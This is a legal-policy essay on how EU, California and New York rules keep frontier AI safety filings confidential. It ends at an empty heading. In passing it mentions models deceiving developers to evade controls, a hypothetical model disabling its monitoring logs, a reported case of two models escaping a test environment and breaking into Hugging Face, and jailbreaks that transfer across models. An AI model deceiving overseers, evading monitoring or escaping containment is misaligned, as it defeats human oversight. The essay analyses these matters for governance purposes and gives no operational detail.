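# Confidentiality of frontier AI model documentation held by regulators

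## What regulators hold and how the law keeps it confidential

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them document how they trained a model, which dangerous abilities they tested for, what the tests showed, how they protect it from theft, and what went wrong once people used it. For years the companies mostly decided how much of this outsiders would see. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require them to give some of it to a public authority and restrict who may read it.

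In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It has more to supervise for models "with systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both put the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Developers file documents with the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, in California and with an office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York.

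### Four kinds of document

Some documents are public from the start. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must post a transparency report on its website. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. (Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.) Only what the developer redacts before posting stays confidential.

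Other documents, such as the EU's technical documentation, stay with the developer until an official asks for them. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the Act's rules for general-purpose models as a set of tiers. Authorities can demand the technical file, companies that build the model into their own products get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Until the AI Office demands the technical file, it has no copy and so generally nothing to release.

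A developer may also have to submit documents in confidence on a regular schedule, without being asked. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company can use a powerful model internally long before it sells access to it. The state already has a portal for these filings, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

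Developers must also report critical safety incidents to regulators. One of the four types of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers such an event has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

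A single finding can pass through all of these channels. Suppose a company's testers learn that a new model gives useful help with a pathogen. The detailed results go into the company's files, which the AI Office may request. If staff are already using the model, the finding may appear in a quarterly summary to California. The company publishes a few sentences about it in the transparency report at release. If somebody later uses the model to cause mass harm, an incident report follows. Whether "the safety evaluation" is confidential therefore depends on which version is meant.

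### Four legal tools

A confidentiality duty legally bars an authority and its staff from disclosing information they hold. Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes this duty on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. The Trade Secrets Act, an older US federal law, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

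A public-records exemption has the narrower effect of removing a category of document from the public's right to request agency records. Anyone can use that right, even if they are not a party to a legal proceeding. In California, requesters don't have to give their names, and the agency has ten days to respond. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments.

An exemption from a public-records law lets an agency withhold a document but does not require it to, although people often read "exempt from disclosure" as "secret". For example, a hypothetical developer, Northlight, reports to a hypothetical state agency that one of its models switched off the logging meant to monitor it. The state's statute exempts such reports from the public-records law and contains no other rule about secrecy. A journalist requests the report, and the agency lawfully refuses.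 A month later, the agency's director decides that other developers should know about the failure and posts the report on the agency's website. Northlight objects that the report was exempt, but the exemption only allowed the agency to refuse requests for the report and did not limit its power to publish it. To stop the director, Northlight needs some other rule, such as a confidentiality duty or a trade-secrets statute.

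In both California and New York, public records exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. *California Public Records Act Primer* (Chadwick, Loy and colleagues, 2023) explains that a California agency may generally release an exempt record unless another law prohibits it. An agency that deliberately discloses information may lose the right to claim the exemption afterwards, so releasing a document to some people can open it to everyone. In *Capital Newspapers Div. of Hearst Corp. v. Burns* (1986), New York's highest court called the wording of that state's exemptions permissive and left disclosure to the agency's discretion.

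Federal law has both an exemption from disclosure and a prohibition on it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) cites *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that exemptions under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do not require agencies to withhold information. The Trade Secrets Act, however, prohibits agencies from disclosing confidential business information. A company that expects an agency to release such information can sue to prevent it, in a reverse FOIA suit. The case law has changed since the guidance was issued, but the distinction between exemption and prohibition still holds.

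California requires its Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to personnel with a "specific need to know", and New York has a similar, more loosely worded restriction. Arguably, an agency could not publish on its website a report that most of its own staff may not open, but this is an inference. In both states, the limit applies to reports about internal use and does not expressly mention incident reports in general.

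The two state laws allow a developer to redact the frameworks and transparency reports it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply only to what the developer publishes and are separate from an agency's duty to keep the files it holds confidential.

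### What disclosure would cost

The laws protect overlapping interests. The two American state laws list trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The EU AI Act lists trade secrets and other intellectual property, public and national security, inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, and classified information. It does not list a developer's cybersecurity separately, though its list is expressly open-ended.

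A trade secret has value only while it stays secret, so one release destroys it permanently. A rival who read the full account of how a company trained its best model could skip some of the expensive experiments behind it. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is secret, draws commercial value from being secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Margoni and King argue that these tests generally fit bounded know-how better than huge collections of training text assembled from public sources.

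The cybersecurity interest largely concerns model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards. A published list of who has access to the weights, and which intrusions the company would fail to notice, would help that thief considerably. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still calls for more openness about security, because outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers use some well-understood protections, such as insider-threat detection. A company could confirm that it uses these protections without describing how its own are set up.

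National security overlaps with both, because a hostile government gains from stolen weights and, while defenders are still patching their systems, from an exact account of what a model can do in a cyberattack.

Disclosure harms investigations in a different way, because a company that can read the regulator's file learns what the regulator suspects and what it has missed. Chadwick and colleagues cite a California Supreme Court case on police files, in which the court explained that even a routine transport receipt can show a careful reader which clues detectives have followed. The California Legislature raised a related concern about AI incidents in the finding that justifies SB 53's secrecy, writing that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

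People disclose more to someone who keeps confidences, which gives regulators another reason for discretion that the state lists leave out. The Act's preamble hints at this reason. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives trustful cooperation between authorities as the purpose of confidentiality. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of secrecy used to encourage reporting. NASA runs the system for the US aviation regulator and takes confidential reports of safety incidents. The analogy is looser for frontier developers, who must report or face a penalty. But the law can compel a report more easily than it can compel candor, and the requirement for "a short and plain statement" leaves the developer room to say little.

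### Why a safety evaluation can be dangerous to publish

A document about a model's safety could itself do harm. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it to, and they try to defeat the safeguards that should make it refuse. A thorough record of the test contains the requests, the tricks that got past the safeguards, and perhaps the model's answers, which together give an attacker working instructions.

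It is also not enough for a developer to fix its own model before publishing a test. Bommasani and colleagues note that many models share the same vulnerabilities, and they cite research in which jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) written for one language model also worked on many others. A company could fix its product and publish the old test in good faith, yet still give readers a method that works on a competitor's model.

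The same fact is also a reason against keeping the file secret. If other models share the flaw, their developers need to know about it, and they won't learn of it from a report that only a few officials may open. The California report therefore recommends setting up channels to warn every affected company, and disclosing specific vulnerabilities only after those companies have been notified. It sees little danger in publishing general descriptions of risk, particularly of risks that other models have already shown. It also rejects "security through obscurity", which means relying on a system's weaknesses staying unknown to keep it safe. This approach seems right, because the existence and seriousness of a danger can usually be made public even when the details needed to exploit it cannot. But it requires someone to review the document passage by passage, which agencies can avoid by using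 blanket exemptions.

### Trust but verify

The California report is also the main source of the ideas behind the American state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI safety bill. Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Li Fei-Fei led the group that delivered it on June 17, 2025. Its motto is "trust but verify". It argues that policy should draw on what developers say, because they know the most about their models, but that somebody independent should be able to check it, because developers also have money at stake.

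Much of the argument rests on the histories of tobacco and oil. By the 1950s tobacco companies' private research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed how uncertain the science was. The first American warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out and ended in a 1998 settlement, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies repeated the pattern. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Both histories are strong examples of what happens when a company alone holds the evidence, but they are a weaker guide to the choice between public disclosure and a confidential filing, since officials lacked much of the research too.

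The report leans towards disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have few people to look for it. It accepts that disclosure to a carefully chosen audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor, will sometimes be appropriate. It also says commercially sensitive material can go to government at little risk, so long as the government can keep it secure.

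The report took no position on any bill, but lawmakers used it within weeks. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked the enlarged SB 53 to the report's "trust, but verify" approach. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a version of the bill from that summer described it as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. New York's amended act then repeated several of California's legislative findings almost word for word.

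These laws provide for verification by officials but not by outsiders. Suppose a developer files an assessment admitting a serious risk from a model its staff use every day, and the agency does nothing. Officials may have read it carefully and judged the risk acceptable, rightly or wrongly, or nobody may have opened the file. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. A court, a journalist or a rival expert can usually test a regulator's decision by examining the material the regulator reviewed, but here they have no access to it.

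Developers can widen the gap by claiming confidentiality for too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies may label basic features of an AI system proprietary and so undermine the EU AI Act's transparency duties. The warning concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but makers of general-purpose models have the same temptation.

California's constitution places a modest check on laws that limit public access to government records. Such a law must come with findings that show the interest it protects and the need to protect it, and courts must read the limit narrowly. For SB 53, the legislature met the findings requirement with one sentence that covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' disclosures together. It found that such files may contain dangerous information but gave no way to tell which ones do.

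Margoni and King would put the burden of justifying secrecy on the company. They start from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a blanket claim of trade secrecy defeat a person's right of access, and required an authority to weigh the claim case by case. Under their proposed reading of the Act, an AI model provider would have to substantiate its claim to secrecy, and an authority would decide and record reasons that others can review. The case itself was not about AI model files. Outsiders still would not see the evidence, but the recorded reasons would give them a decision to challenge, which an unexplained refusal does not.

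## The EU AI Act: Article 78 and the AI Office's files

In the EU, the AI Office would weigh a model developer's claim to secrecy. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand any document it needs to check a developer's compliance, and to test the model. Article 78 of the Act limits what the office, and everyone who works with it, may do with the material, but it does not entitle a company to withhold a file from the office. Part of the argument about trade secrets in the Act comes from confusing these limits with a right to withhold.

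### What arrives without a request

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers of models with systemic risk have to send the AI Office fairly little without being asked. They must notify the European Commission that they have such a model. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure the Commission is reviewing. This is a tenth of the American states' threshold.

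They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", though Article 55 of the Act sets no deadline in days. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Most of the information the AI Office receives without requesting it comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, more than 25 companies signed it, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

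The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a Model Report. The report describes the model and its abilities, how the signatory identified, tested and reduced each systemic risk, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes samples of testers' prompts and the model's answers, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Of all the EU files, the Model Report is the closest to a detailed test record that could help an attacker. The signatory must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A signatory that supplies an interim version in good faith has up to 15 more business days to submit the full report.

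The same chapter gives a signatory two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category goes beyond the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

A company that has not signed the Code does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. It must instead show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties, and the office can still ask for the underlying evidence.

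Other people can add to the files too. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. If an employee submits an internal evaluation through the whistleblower tool, Article 78 covers that copy as well, because the office obtained it in the course of its work.

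### What the AI Office has to ask for

The main item is the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to write and keep up to date. Some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices in training, the type and origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also include its evaluation methods and results and describe its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

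The Code's Transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), turns the general part of that list into a Model Documentation Form. A signatory has the information ready when the model goes on the market, keeps each old version until ten years after that date, and publishes a contact address for requests. The AI Office can ask for a single element of the form. Downstream providers can ask for additional information they need and normally receive it within 14 days. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

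Article 91 lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires or for additional information necessary to assess compliance, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

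Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds. The office may test whether a provider complies if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In both cases it first consults the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

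In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) made clear how deep such a test can go. Evaluators may get the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it. The regulation allows them at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could work out from its logs what the office suspected. An evaluation therefore produces a file that the company may never have seen, and keeping that file confidential protects the regulator from the company.

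### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities that police AI products, the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It does not stop the developer from publishing its own Model Report.

Article 78 lists five interests to protect, and only the first, which covers intellectual property and commercial secrets, belongs to the company. The other four concern enforcement of the Act, security, legal proceedings and classified information. A company's consent therefore probably does not settle whether the AI Office can release a document. Suppose a developer agrees that the office may publish its whole Model Report, and one passage explains how testers bypassed the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping someone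 make a pathogen. The developer can waive the protection of its trade secrets but not of public security, so the office might still have to withhold that passage.

Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. This limit applies when an official drafts a request, and it discourages collecting everything in case it proves useful. Authorities must also take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, though the article specifies no technical standard. They must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

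Deletion protects the company, but it also makes the regulator harder to check. If an investigator asks in 2030 whether the AI Office overlooked a warning in a 2026 file, the office may already have lawfully deleted the file. The investigator would then depend on the company's copy. A signatory should still have a copy of the Model Documentation, at least, under the Code's ten-year rule.

The third paragraph of Article 78 requires an authority to consult the national authority that supplied information in confidence, and the body using the AI system, before disclosing that information. This applies only to high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only when disclosure would endanger public and national security. The authority does not have to consult the model's developer, and Article 78 does not give the developer a right to be told in advance that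 the AI Office will share its file with another authority.

The fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and everyone's duties to provide information under national criminal law. This may be the most useful sentence in the article for frontier models. If a Model Report reveals a jailbreak that probably works on several companies' models, Article 78 does not by itself stop the office from alerting the other companies, though it does not require the office to do so.

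The last paragraph of Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. The regulator's country must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Because the paragraph refers to the regulatory authorities of "third countries", it is uncertain whether a US state agency, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, could qualify.

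Two shorter provisions apply Article 78 to model providers' documentation. Article 53(7), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, covers any information or documentation obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets. The third paragraph of *Article 55* does the same for the extra material from providers of systemic-risk models, such as risk assessments and incident reports. Articles 91 and 92 contain no such clause and hardly need one, since Article 78 binds the Commission directly. Article 53(7) also extends a confidentiality rule written mainly for authorities to private companies, because downstream providers obtain documentation under Article 53 and the Code treats what they receive as subject to Article 78.

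### Who can read the files

| Reader | Condition for access | Main confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Their work of supervising models | Article 78 and the EU treaties' rule of professional secrecy |
| National market surveillance authorities | They cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system without information about the model inside it | Article 78 |
| Scientific panel | The panel substantiates its need and the Commission agrees to ask the provider | Article 78 |
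| Appointed evaluators | The Commission appoints them after checking their independence and security | Article 78 and professional secrecy |
| Outside lawyers and experts for a provider facing a fine | The Commission has issued preliminary findings | Terms of disclosure that the Commission sets |
| Regulators outside the EU | The exchange is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement exists | That arrangement |

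Article 78 sets no rule on which AI Office staff may open a given file, whereas California limits its internal-use reports to people with a specific need to know. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does bind EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave the job.

A national authority has to go through the AI Office to get information from the files. Suppose a French regulator is investigating a recruitment tool that a small company built on a large developer's model, and neither company will explain how the model handles certain inputs. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the regulator must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within 30 days, the office supplies whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool complies, but the regulator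 cannot browse the model's file.

That route will be little used for a while. The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some national authorities are also being set up late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

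National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, have to go through the market surveillance authority to get the documents they need for their mandates. Under Article 77, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to whatever they obtain.

The scientific panel cannot demand documents from a company. It must explain its need to the Commission, which may send the request if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. An outside evaluator can see far more, potentially including the weights, so the July 2026 regulation sets conditions on the appointment. The Commission must consider whether the evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether it has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also examine the evaluator's information security. The provider may object to the choice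 on stated grounds but cannot veto it, and the Commission may end the appointment if the evaluator fails to protect confidential information.

A provider facing a possible fine has a right to defend itself, but the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets, such as those of a downstream provider that complained. After issuing preliminary findings, the Commission gives the provider every document they cite, with confidential passages removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the Commission knows in advance, can read the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities. They must not tell their client what the file contains. If one of them takes a job with the client or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both that person and the client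 must inform the Commission.

### The exception for revealing misconduct

Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The directive lets companies sue people who take or reveal their secrets, but its Article 5 requires courts to reject such claims when people acted to exercise free expression, including press freedom; to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest; or to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognizes. Courts must also reject claims over workers' disclosures to their representatives. Margoni and King see the cross-reference as confirming that trade secrecy is a conditional right, which must sometimes yield to other interests.

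Article 5 was written as a defence for somebody facing a lawsuit, so it fits awkwardly into a duty on officials. Northlight, the hypothetical developer, might admit in its Model Report that a common trick defeats its safeguards while advertising that they hold. If an AI Office employee gave that passage to a newspaper to protect the public, the exception may stop Northlight from arguing that the passage was a trade secret. But Article 78 would still protect its other four interests, because the exception appears only in the item on commercial secrets. The employee would also still have a duty of professional secrecy, and so could be in serious trouble.

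The exception is probably more useful to the AI Office as an institution. If the office decides that users need to know about the false claim, the company cannot block publication merely by calling the evidence a trade secret. The office would still have to consider whether describing the trick would endanger anyone, but it could avoid most of that problem by publishing the contradiction without describing the trick.

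### Which rules apply in December 2026

Article 78 applies from 2 August 2025, according to the *Article 113* page of the EU AI Act site, a widely used reference run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The site also labels Article 78 as coming into force on 2 August 2026, which is wrong. The mistake is understandable, because most of the chapter containing Article 78 follows the Act's general start date of August 2026.

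The powers to demand documents and evaluate models did not apply until that later date. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 113 does not include Articles 88 to 93 among the provisions that apply early. So for a year, the AI Office had to keep confidential whatever providers gave it, but could not use Articles 91 and 92 to compel them to give anything.

The only major amendment since then did not change the confidentiality rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left Articles 53, 55, 78, 91 and 92 unchanged. It also widened the AI Office's supervision of finished AI systems. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The big developers' own chatbots fit this description.

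For those systems, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to preserve data, powers that Articles 91 and 92 do not mention. It may use the information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. It must share its monitoring experts' findings with the relevant national authorities. It must also publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, including the company's name and the main content, while taking account of confidential information. The AI Office may therefore hold two sets of files on a frontier developer, one about its model and one about its chatbot, under somewhat different rules.

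### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September for requests to more than 30 companies. The dates probably differ because the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

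According to the same Spanish account, one set of requests covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and focused on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training content. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

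The office headed the document "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because, under the new rules for AI systems, a company may lawfully leave a "simple request" unanswered. Under Article 91, which has no such category, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

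The AI Office may not be able to read everything it is entitled to. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Other officials may handle the written replies, but 36 is a small number of people to review documentation from more than 30 companies, along with the weights and source code that the law now lets the office access.

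An episode from the same month suggests that the channels through which companies report without being asked can fail too. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention break-ins as such, so OpenAI may have had no statutory duty to report this one, though the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer to covering it. Confidentiality was not the reason the regulator didn't know, since the company told the public at least as soon as it told the regulator.

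### Can a trade secret keep the regulator out?

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, a 2025 Oxford post by the Maltese lawyer Gauci, warns of companies overclaiming secrecy and argues that Article 78 puts regulators at a disadvantage. Regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", he writes, while a company can delay or block access by asserting a trade secret with little evidence. He also faults the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to an authority. He would give companies 30 days to prove that disclosure would cause a specific harm, and require those that fail to hand over the material in a secure setting.

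Much of this does not match the enacted text. Gauci attributes a phrase about not hindering enforcement to Article 78, but the article does not contain it. "Strictly necessary" limits what an authority may request and does not address whether a company may refuse. Margoni and King more accurately read the article as restricting how authorities pass information on, without changing the provider's duty to disclose it to them. A provider that withheld its training method from the AI Office on grounds of secrecy would be refusing a lawful request and risking a fine.

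The complaint still holds in a weaker form. A company can argue that a particular document is not strictly necessary, and it can answer narrowly and wait to see whether the office notices. Both tactics take up a small office's time. Gauci wrote before the July 2026 regulation, which adds some of the procedures he found missing, including security checks on outside experts and a way for named outsiders to read secret documents under binding terms.

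Secrecy claims carry more weight once the AI Office holds a file and somebody else wants to see it, and Margoni and King's approach is more useful here. Their main concern is the public summary of training content, but their test also works for other documents. It requires a company to identify the secret precisely. They cite a survey by the EU's intellectual property office in which courts in several member states rejected claims as vague as "all company information". They would also read "confidential business information" to mean only trade secrets, so that a company could not use the looser phrase to protect material that doesn't legally qualify as a trade secret.

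The test would give mixed results for a Model Report. A company's method for choosing and filtering training data could well qualify, and Margoni and King consider such a method a better candidate than the data it selects. An unusual technique for making a model more capable could qualify too. A hypothetical finding that the safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts is harder to call a trade secret. Publishing it might embarrass the company and drive away customers, but a rival could not use the number to build a better model. If the AI Office had a good reason to withhold the finding, the reason would more likely be public security than trade secrecy.

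Parts of the EU system already work the way Margoni and King recommend. When a provider facing a fine asks for the file, the Commission may require whoever supplied a document to mark the business secrets in it. The Commission is not bound by these markings, and weighs the provider's need to see each document against the harm that disclosure would do. But the procedure exists to give the accused company a fair defence. It does not cover requests from users, researchers or the press, which fall under a separate EU law on access to documents.

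### The regulator as a target

Even a well-written confidentiality rule cannot protect a regulator's files from people willing to break the law. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, announced that it had been hit by a cyberattack. The attackers had accessed documents from the application for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency was then reviewing. BioNTech said that the attack had not breached either company's own systems.

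In January 2021 some of the stolen material appeared online, including internal emails about the review. The agency said the perpetrators had altered some of the emails before posting them, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. It had already recommended the vaccine for approval, and it said the attack had not delayed its work. But the leak damaged confidence, which was hard to repair because the fullest rebuttal would have been to publish the original emails, and those were confidential.

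A stolen AI Office file could be more dangerous than stolen vaccine data. Vaccine data might help a competitor or feed a rumour, but a Model Report may contain working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, possibly across several companies' products. The office also keeps these reports in one place, so a single break-in could expose what an attacker would otherwise have to steal from each developer separately. If someone doctored a report to claim that a popular model had helped build a weapon, the office would face the same difficulty as the medicines agency.

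Several features of the EU rules reduce the exposure. Documents cannot be stolen from the AI Office if they stay with the provider until somebody requests them, or if the office has deleted them. The office can test a model through the provider's interface without taking a copy of the weights, and it can require lawyers to read sensitive papers at the Commission's premises. Each of these precautions also leaves the office with less evidence of its own, and the office has to rely on the provider to honour a promise to keep a document for ten years.

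## Asking the European Commission for a Model Report

The AI Act gives the public no right to read the AI Office's files, but an older law might. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) lets people ask the European Commission, and so the AI Office, for any document it holds, including those sent by companies. Only EU citizens and people and organisations based in the EU have this right.

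Suppose a journalist in Dublin asks for the Model Report on the newest model from Northlight, the hypothetical developer. Northlight has signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office has a copy. Among other things, the report describes a way to bypass the model's safeguards against helping to make a pathogen, explains how Northlight filters its training data, and records that the safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts.

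### The request and Northlight's reply

The journalist can file her request through the Commission's online portal. She must give her name and postal address, but she does not have to explain why she wants the report. Under its rules for handling such requests, the Commission must refuse to tell Northlight who she is (European Commission, 2024).

She has to ask for an existing document, because the law doesn't cover questions such as "how often do Northlight's safeguards fail?" and the Commission need not write anything new to answer them. Her request covers only what the Commission holds on the day it registers it. If Northlight sends an updated report a week later, she has to ask again.

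The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 if the request is complex or large. During that time, it normally consults the company that wrote the document, which may get as little as five working days to object. The Commission can skip this consultation if it clearly has to refuse the request or if releasing the document would clearly harm nobody. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission decides without its input.

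A company that responds to an access request by claiming the whole document is confidential is likely to lose. In 2015 another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for the main clinical study of Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC claimed the entire report was confidential and refused to mark particular passages. The agency itself blacked out some details, such as batch numbers and discussions with the American drug regulator, and decided to release the rest.

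PTC sued and lost, first in the General Court and then on appeal in the Court of Justice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company must explain, before the agency decides, what the data are and how their release would specifically harm it. A general fear of misuse is not enough. Margoni and King would put a similar burden on AI developers. Northlight would therefore do better to mark the pages on data filtering and explain what a rival could do with them.

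A company can delay release for years even if it eventually loses in court. If the Commission decides to publish over Northlight's objection, it must notify Northlight and wait ten working days, during which Northlight can ask the General Court to suspend the decision. PTC obtained a suspension in July 2016 and finally lost its case in January 2020, more than four years after the agency had decided to release the study.

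### Whether Article 78 settles the request

Nothing in Article 78 of the AI Act exempts AI files from Regulation 1049/2001, though Northlight might argue that the article already makes its report confidential. The article, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* page, requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and Regulation 1049/2001 is Union law.

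A dispute over X, the social media platform, is the closest guide to how the AI Act and the EU's access law fit together. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the risk assessment that X had filed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission refused. The Digital Services Act has its own secrecy rule, but in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission accepted that the act and the access law have equal status and that neither expressly overrides the other. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act.

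Article 339, the treaty rule on professional secrecy, does not settle the request either. It forbids officials to disclose information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy", in particular information about companies, but does not specify how much of a given document is of that kind. In the X dispute, the European Ombudsman took the view in *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) that a platform may withhold only what people can reasonably regard as sensitive. On this reading, an official who leaks Northlight's report breaks the secrecy rule, but one who releases parts of it after a proper decision under the access law probably does not.

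Article 78 and Article 339 are therefore relevant to the decision but do not determine it. They are evidence that the report contains sensitive material, and they support the Commission's argument, discussed below, that it need not examine such files page by page.

### Reading the report passage by passage

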